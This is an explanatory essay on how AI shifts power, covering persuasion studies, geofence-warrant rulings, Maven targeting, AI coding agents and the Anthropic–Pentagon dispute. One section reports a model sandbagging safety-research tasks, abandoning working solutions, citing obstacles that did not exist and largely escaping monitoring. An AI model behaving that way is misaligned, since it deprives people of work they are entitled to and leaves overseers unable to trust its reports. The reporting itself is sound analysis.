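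The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive version, about 30 per cent of the claims the researchers could check were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. A party that trains a model only to persuade may therefore misinform voters even if nobody asked the model to lie.

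A 9-point effect in a paid survey is unlikely to produce a 9-point shift in an election. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while a voter can end the conversation at any time. The effect also fades, although over a third of it remained after a month. A person who moves from 20 to 29 on the scale still disagrees with the statement, so her vote may stay the same.

Suppose 2 per cent of voters would have such a conversation without being paid, a month before an election, and 40 per cent of a 9-point effect lasts until they vote. The average change across all voters is

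0.02 × 9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07 points

If 60 per cent of voters used an assistant that argued for the same side, the average shift across all voters would be about 2.2 points. So the number of people an assistant reaches could matter more than further improvements in how well it argues.

In a real campaign, the opposing side also responds. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. A long conversation with an AI system might be more persuasive than a leaflet or a short visit, but a test of this would have to let voters ignore the system and then measure how they voted.

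The one-sided conversations in the survey are closer to ordinary life in a country where the government decides which assistants people may use. Citizens there might hear the government's case every day without ever hearing a reply. Short experiments can't show whether years of this would strengthen the effect or lead people to distrust the assistant. The result could differ from place to place, as the effects of Nazi radio broadcasts did.

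### From following one car to searching everyone's past

American courts have had to decide when more surveillance becomes a different kind of act. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search for evidence. If a technique doesn't count as a search, the amendment doesn't restrict it, however many people the police use it on. The most recent major decision, the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), builds on earlier cases about tracking.

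In United States v. Knotts (1983), the US Supreme Court decided that police had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to help them follow a car, because anyone could see the car on the road. The justices added that different principles might apply if technology ever allowed much more sweeping surveillance.

In United States v. Jones (2012), five justices ruled against the government because its agents had trespassed on a car by attaching a GPS device to it. An overlapping group of five thought that tracking someone's movements for a long time was a search even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito treated a practical limit on surveillance as something the law should protect. Following a suspect for weeks had been so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, he argued, and people had reasonably come to expect that they would not.

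In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Court reasoned that people carry phones into places a car can't go, such as homes and doctors' offices, and that phone companies keep records about everyone, so police can reconstruct the movements of someone they did not suspect at the time. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply it because people can hardly live a normal life without a phone. It left open whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

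After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, the police had video of him apparently talking on a phone, but no name. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had turned on, recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 metres. Google gave the police anonymous records for 19 people, then longer records for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

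Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's phone-location records from a technology company, even if the records cover only two hours. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, making the vote six to three, but his reason was that the records were Chatrie's property.

The justices left a lower court, the Fourth Circuit, to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether the police had a good enough reason for each step and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough. That court can also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, because the police relied on it in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that they may, so Chatrie will probably not benefit from the ruling.

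Gorsuch challenged the majority to explain why tracking a man digitally for two hours is a search when an officer may follow him for two hours without a warrant. The answer in Kagan's reasoning is that an officer has to decide whom to follow and then follow him, whereas police with access to the database can choose any two hours from the past movements of millions of people. In Jones, the justices who looked beyond trespass were concerned with how much the police learned about one person. By Chatrie, the concern was how many people police could look up, and how far back. Because police could look up so many people, obtaining even a small amount of information about each counted as a search.

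Kagan's approach differs from Bankston and Soltani's rule about tenfold cuts in cost. She rejected the idea that an intrusion must reach a certain size before the Fourth Amendment applies. For example, an officer who opens a front door only a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have gone further and ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. The police first asked for fuller records and account details for all 19 people. They narrowed the list to nine only because Google's staff insisted, as the judge's warrant did not require it. Even the records for those nine showed journeys to homes, a school and a hospital.

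### The dissent and the problem of drawing a line

Alito's reasoning in Jones about the cost of surveillance had helped lead to Carpenter, but he dissented in both Carpenter and Chatrie. In Chatrie he argued that two hours of location data from around a credit union revealed far less than a week or more of someone's movements. He also thought Chatrie had chosen to share his data, since only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn the service on and had warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, while saying little about how much it would record.

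Alito also thought the Court should not have taken the case, because the ruling would not help Chatrie and Google had already changed its service. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with that part of the dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not object to hearing the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

Alito's argument about other kinds of record is the hardest for the majority to answer. Card payments can reveal a person's donations, doctors and favourite bars, yet bank records still have no protection under the Fourth Amendment. He asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and the majority did not settle the question. AI makes it more pressing, because software that combines payments, purchases and messages may be able to work out where someone was without any location record,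 which would make protecting location records alone less useful.

### Records a government buys or already has

The Chatrie ruling sets out what police need when they demand location records from a company. The justices did not consider agencies that buy the records, or that use AI to analyse records they already have. In CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026), Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight argues that Congress needs to forbid agencies from buying such data without a warrant.

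Suppose a city has lawfully kept five years of number-plate records from cameras on public roads. Officers could always look up a single car. Then the police ask an AI system to list everyone who regularly parks near a union office on evenings when the union meets, and to describe their other habits. The police have obtained no new records, so a rule about obtaining records may not apply.

The city's lawyers could cite Knotts, since anyone could have seen the cars. The drivers' lawyers could answer with Kagan's principle that a new technology should not expose what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. Her objection to how easily police could search everyone's past supports the drivers, but her decision itself concerns access to phone-location records, so a court could reasonably rule for either side.

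Private ownership makes such records even harder to control. Businesses, residents' associations and other customers of Flock own the number-plate records that their cameras collect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how private citizens and police share records informally, which lets federal agencies get round state laws. If neither courts nor legislatures set a limit, an AI supplier might try to set one, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

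A company can also limit the government's access to records by no longer holding them itself. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This restores a practical limit like the one that disappeared when courts put their paper files online. Many other companies, including Starbucks, still collect locations through their apps, and police will normally need a warrant to demand those records. Google's change doesn't affect records of people's movements that an agency has already bought from someone else.

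## Whether armies, firms and governments come to need fewer people, and whom they need instead

An agency that buys location records still needs people to search them and act on what they find. The argument that AI will free rulers and owners from other people's cooperation depends on how many such people remain, and on how easily others could take their place. Most of the evidence from 2026 covers a single task, such as choosing a target or rewriting a program. But an organisation's need for people also depends on how many tasks it takes on:

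people needed = (tasks × hours of human work per task) ÷ hours each person works

If an army cuts the work needed for each strike to a tenth but carries out ten times as many strikes, it needs as many people as before.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI into military work. Google left it in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a company that combines data from many sources, became the main contractor. The project's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. It ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike each target and lets users order the strike from the same screen.

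*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used the system to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that is widely thought to be the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The paper doesn't name anyone who made the comparison, cite a record for it or define the performance the two cells had in common. The corps had worked in exercises that ended with firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell had to find a real enemy and avoid civilians. Many of the interviewees had built or used the system, so the claim is best read as an informed estimate by people who wanted the project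 to succeed.

The figure of 20 also leaves out everyone outside the cell. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and when soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse after the weather changed, they went back to the developers to improve it. If each company had ten people on the project, the corps relied on about 230 people, and the ratio falls from 100:1 to about 9:1. That correction is probably too large, since the same developers served other units and the Iraq cell must have had outside help too.

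Much of the saving was in collecting information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes him and cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts. Nobody employed that many, so software that looks at every image is mostly doing work that people had left undone.

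Meanwhile, more people are using Maven. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If that number doubles every six months, as Palantir claims, it would reach about 80,000 a year later. Fewer people may work on each target, but these figures are not evidence that the armed forces need fewer people.

### The war in Iran and the time left for judgement

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used the Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times what was possible before it. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared targets in advance. Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), citing the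 Washington Post, reports that Claude identified and ranked command posts and military sites.

Army leaders had hoped to go even faster, according to Probasco, and aimed for 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split this work evenly, and any three of them had to look at each target, each look could last 24 seconds.

If software did all the collecting, Cukor's analysts could use the time saved to study each target more than thirty times as long, or to study thirty times as many targets as carefully as before. The tenfold rise in strikes suggests that commanders used much of that time to hit more targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but reports no test of this. In earlier trials, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the 18th Airborne.

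One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

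These accounts can all be true. If the record of a building's use is years old, a reviewer who confirms that the software marked the right building will approve the strike. To catch the mistake, she would have to ask when somebody last checked the record and have time to wait for the answer. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether the software made the error, passed on an old one or left people too little time to find it. The assurance that humans make the final decision doesn't settle this, because human review can be brief, as Israeli analysts' checks of Lavender's targets reportedly were.

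Maven mainly reduced the labour needed to gather information and move it between systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this used to involve eight or nine systems. The military had come to need Palantir and Anthropic, and it still needed analysts to confirm what the software had marked, commanders to approve strikes, and pilots and missile crews to carry them out.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

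In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines, so the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day to check them all. Supervision on this scale has to rely mostly on automatic tests.

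*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes a larger project. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

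Software rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. They are also a poor measure of lost jobs. If a company would never have given a team two years for a rewrite, an AI that does it hasn't replaced anyone.

When AI speeds up security reviews, the need for people can shift from finding flaws to checking and repairs. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Claude Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Some of the organisations with early access to the model reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. Fixing them would occupy nearly 600 people for a year if each flaw took one person a working day. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck and advises managers to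 set aside more staff for checks and repairs.

### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, that AI agents working on its own research completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Part of the rise could come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to give agents.

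A success rate of 46 per cent does not free 46 per cent of the staff. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability s, and checking the agent's result takes c hours. If a person then redoes the failures from the start, the average human time per task is

c + (1 − s)T

With AI agents, a three-hour research task that takes half an hour to check would take an average of 2.81 hours at the March success rate and 2.12 hours at the October rate. Doubling the success rate therefore raises the time saved more than fourfold, from about 6 to 29 per cent. But if each check took an hour and a half, researchers would lose time even at the October rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

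Researchers at OpenAI still value the agents highly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey of 101 of them about what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. A team of ten that would make this trade thinks six people with agents are worth at least ten without, a gain of at least two thirds per person. The question was hypothetical and covered a short period, though, and OpenAI did not cut its teams by 40 per cent.

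Human work at OpenAI has shifted from helping colleagues with code towards safety and alignment. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that fewer researchers now ask colleagues for help on an internal channel when their code fails, and that one team has closed its human-staffed support sessions. Documented human work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, through new hires and transfers. Researchers now depend less on colleagues who help with code and more on the model and on people who can tell whether it behaves as it should.

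The company also still needs people to choose what to study. Staff credited humans with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate test in which researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early based on poor data. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work.

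### Jobs in the wider economy

Employment figures for whole economies don't yet show a general fall in the need for workers, as Thompson's summary of the American figures showed. Demand for some groups may still be falling. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show this fall. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that AI chatbots had no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

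The results are compatible if firms keep the staff they have and hire fewer beginners. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also explain part of the American decline. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, so they offer little evidence of what one engineer can now do.

If firms hire fewer beginners, they could depend more on their experienced staff. Somebody has to supervise an agent that rewrites half a million lines of code, and people usually learn to do that by spending years on the kind of work that agents now take over.

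### Two limits on the use of Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when an army comes to rely on a single supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

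On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

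In March Hegseth applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the label under the second law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules that the government acted illegally |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the label under the second law, by two votes to one |

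In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. Officials had feared that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after delivery, but the government conceded that the company lacked the access to do so. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

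The judges in Washington were applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The law in Lin's case is narrower and concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, counted the training that makes Claude decline certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. He also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. He thought it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

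On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, because it had reversed three rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. For now the label stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's models. At the start of December the company made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to approved American public-sector security teams.

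### Whether a supplier should be able to limit a government

The Pentagon argues on practical grounds that a commander shouldn't have to learn during an operation that a supplier objects. It pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the Washington court gave weight to an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin also considered that episode and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

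Another argument, from democracy, is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied that the military makes military decisions, and that Anthropic was only declining to sell its AI for two uses. He argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that "lawful" is too weak a standard for surveillance because the law hasn't caught up with AI. He gave the example that the government can buy personal records without a warrant and use AI to combine them. Chatrie later left open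 the gap that allows these purchases.

A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits on those two uses would rarely have restricted the department. The dispute was mostly about who would decide whether a particular use violated them. For example, if an agency used Claude to analyze location records it had bought on a million people, its lawyers might call that lawful analysis, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance.

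The democratic argument is a persuasive reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers but a much weaker reason to punish one, since the government could have ended the contract and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. Katsas answered that Claude was also in contractors' systems, and that a clean break avoided a slow inquiry into every use. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions at length. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill in Congress in July included language to stop the government from labelling a domestic company a risk for declining contract terms.

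The case also shows that a supplier may gain little power from being needed. The war in Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude because it had no other such model in its classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". But Anthropic had given up its strongest threat by promising not to interrupt military work, and the government could hurt its business elsewhere. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply classified networks.

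When a government has several suppliers, they can block a use only if all of them refuse it. If each of four suppliers had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 24 per cent. Suppliers may not decide independently, however. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If they do, the Pentagon has replaced a supplier but still faces that supplier's limits, although OpenAI's wording may give the government more room to interpret them.

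### Europe's foreign suppliers

A government has fewer ways to put pressure on a foreign AI supplier than on a domestic one. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Palantir's Maven Smart System. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that the defence minister promised that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, with "all the keys in our hands", and said that no European company could offer the same capabilities. France, by contrast, announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

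Poland's servers protect it from some dangers, such as an outsider reading its data. But an army can't keep using an old model forever, so whoever trains the next one keeps some influence. The Washington court made the same point about Anthropic in response to the company's assurance that it had no remote off-switch. Poland must also consider the American government, which has shown that it will press its own AI companies hard when it dislikes their terms.

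The European Union wants more computing capacity of its own. On 13 November European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned to build seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence, according to Xinhua. Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, EUbusiness reported.

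In Emerson's terms, Europe is trying to reduce its dependence by creating another source of AI. European governments could run open-weight models in the new computing centres without Palantir's servers or Anthropic's permission. But the best open models are Chinese, and a ministry that wanted the newest closed model would still have to ask an American company. The centres would also need advanced chips, most of which come from a few suppliers outside Europe.

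### Whether AI staff do what they are told

Soldiers and officials who dislike an order can also obey it slowly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported similar behavior in its model GPT-6 Astra, which did noticeably less on tasks described as safety research than on matching tasks described as work on AI's capabilities, often without disclosing it. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this.

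IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that one researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI found no evidence that the first model was deliberately working against safety research, and thinks the simplest explanation is that it was too cautious about tasks that looked ethically doubtful. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says the company held back a later version, partly because that version strayed outside its instructions and didn't report its own work well enough.

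So a ruler can't assume that AI staff will obey. That offers citizens little comfort, because the model held back on work meant to make AI safer. Unlike a soldier's reluctance, this behaviour is also something the developer can try to train away, and OpenAI is already looking for the cause. Meanwhile, an organisation that relies on such a model needs people who know the work well enough to notice when the model has quietly done less, and preferably a second model to compare it with.

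### Who is left to refuse

All of these organisations still need human cooperation, so the claim that AI removes that need is, for now, too strong. The Pentagon needed its supplier so much that it kept using Claude in a war even after the president had banned the model. A team supported GitHub's engineer, and OpenAI moved people into safety work as its agents improved.

The evidence better supports the more limited claim that a leader may need fewer people, and different ones, to agree to a given operation. This matters even if total employment doesn't fall, because a smaller staff on an operation includes fewer people who might object. Suppose each person working on an unlawful operation independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 86 per cent with 2,000 staff and 2 per cent with 20.

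The people who remain may each have more power. A leader can easily replace one of 2,000 clerks, but not the only company whose model runs on her classified network, or the few engineers who understand it. In selectorate theory, such people can demand a lot, but their demands need not help anyone else. Anthropic asked for limits that would also have protected citizens, and lost its contract. Another supplier might ask only for a higher price. By contrast, when conscripts won the vote, other men of their class gained it too.

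## Whether new capabilities change what actors want

A leader who needs fewer people's agreement because of AI can carry out plans that others would once have blocked. She may have had these plans for years, or she may have formed them only because of AI. The difference matters to anyone trying to restrain her, because if she loses access to AI, she may abandon the plans it led her to form but will look for another way to carry out the older ones.

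### Four kinds of change

Sometimes a new capability lets actors do what they already wanted to do. A tax office that audits one return in 200 would usually like to check them all, and will do so once software makes each check cheap enough. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that after the 1911 census, officials used punched-card machines to work out returning soldiers' pensions and keep track of local crime, which they would have wanted to do anyway.

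People can also change their goals to suit the means they have, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). One of his examples is NASA. After it had put men on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft, trips to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. The argument for each was that the country should not break up such a capable organisation.

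Competition can change the aims of a whole industry without changing anyone's mind. Suppose there are 100 newspapers of equal size. The ninety that try to inform their readers grow by 5 per cent a year, while the ten that publish whatever AI predicts will get the most clicks grow by 20 per cent. After twenty years those ten have about 62 per cent of the business, so most of the industry pursues clicks even though no editor has changed her goals. Gradual disempowerment could involve the same process among firms and states.

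Finally, advice from AI can shift its user's judgement without orders or pressure from competitors. A manager who asks an assistant every week which complaints deserve attention might, after a year, rank them much as the assistant does.

### Taking the tool away

One way to tell whether an actor has a new goal or just a new way of pursuing an old one is to ask whether it would still want the outcome without the tool. Wanting has to mean being willing to give something up, since most people would welcome almost anything that required no sacrifice. The tax office's goal is clearly an old one, because without the software it would still ask for more auditors.

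The test can mislead when AI has changed someone's judgement. The manager may keep ranking complaints in the assistant's order after she stops using it, which would make a new aim look like an old one. So we also need to know what she wanted before she had the assistant. The test also misses the effect of competition unless someone applies it to the whole industry by asking which newspapers would have survived without AI.

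AI could let a city fine everyone who drops litter, crosses against the lights or drives slightly too fast. The city's existing fines suggest that it did not always want full enforcement, though officials may argue that it did because the law already forbids all of this. For example, if the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one offence in 500, a driver who goes slightly over the limit 100 times a year can expect to pay $40. If cameras catch every offence and she drives as before, she will owe $20,000. The council probably would not have chosen a $200 fine if it had expected to catch everyone.

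As cameras make detection certain, a council that wants safer streets can reduce the fine and still deter people. Its goal doesn't depend on the cameras, so if it lost them it would still want wardens outside schools. Another council might adapt its goals to the technology by keeping the $200 fine, budgeting for the income and looking for other offences that the cameras can recognise.

Older machines for enforcing rules gave better evidence of what their owners wanted. Shevlane and Dafoe mention speed bumps, and cars that make a loud noise until the driver fastens the seat belt. Each enforces one rule, so somebody had to decide that the rule was worth the expense. A system that can check behaviour against any written rule makes that decision unnecessary, so a city might enforce a forgotten by-law simply because it was still on the books.

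The test is harder to apply to OpenAI, which said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI had this ambition before agents made it plausible. Its 2018 charter already described AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which includes research. The deadline is new, and OpenAI could hardly have set a realistic one before agents began to finish research tasks. Competition may also play a part. A company that would prefer to go more slowly might set such a date because it expects a rival to get there first.

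Reverse adaptation happens when people change their goals to fit the means they have. This would happen at OpenAI if the company began to choose research questions because its agents could finish them, and dropped important ones because they couldn't. The agents' abilities are already uneven: they are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users.

### When a score replaces the purpose

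The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a similar change in individuals in *Value Capture* (2024). One of his relatives went on a long European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more.

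Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate her practical reasoning. Nguyen's examples include school rankings, citation rates and Twitter likes. Numbers have an advantage because they are clear, both when people think privately and when they justify themselves to others. But people whose values are captured stop working out what they value in the light of their own experience and instead, in Nguyen's phrase, buy their values "off the rack". In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he adds that value capture can also happen to people whose values are still developing.

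Winner had noticed something similar in American schools. The college entrance examination did not test writing because computers could score only the pencil marks on a test sheet. An official at the testing organisation reported that teachers expected schools to stop valuing writing as a result.

An organisation that gives its AI systems measurable targets could spread this further. Suppose a home-care visit is worth

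value = m × u

where m is the effort spent on what the agency measures, such as arriving on time, and u is the effort spent on what it doesn't, such as noticing that a patient has stopped eating. A carer with ten units of effort who divides them equally produces a value of 25. If she worries about her score, she may divide them 8 to 2, which produces 16. An AI scheduler that optimises only the score will plan visits with no time for u, and their value falls to zero.

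So far the agency only has a bad measure. Value capture happens when its managers see a perfect score and no longer think anything is missing. This becomes more likely if AI uses the same target to plan visits, choose recruits, appraise staff and write the monthly report. When people did these jobs, they disagreed about what made a good visit, which kept the question open.

AI could also have the opposite effect and make organisations less reliant on simple scores, which they use partly because nobody has time to read 10,000 patients' comments. A language model can read them all and report that many patients feel rushed. The effect depends largely on whether managers ask the model for a number or for an account of what patients wrote. Nguyen's examples show how value capture can happen, but not how often it does.

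### Experiments on writing and deciding with AI

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of whether AI changes its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text, and the researchers had set it to favour one side.

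In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they had not simply accepted the suggestions to save time. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 per cent noticed that it was unbalanced. They took the survey in the same session, so the experiment couldn't show whether the change lasted.

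In a follow-up published in March 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that opinions moved towards the assistant's side even among people who used none of its text, and that warning people about bias made no difference. Reading an AI's text can also shift opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position on the issue and on related policies.

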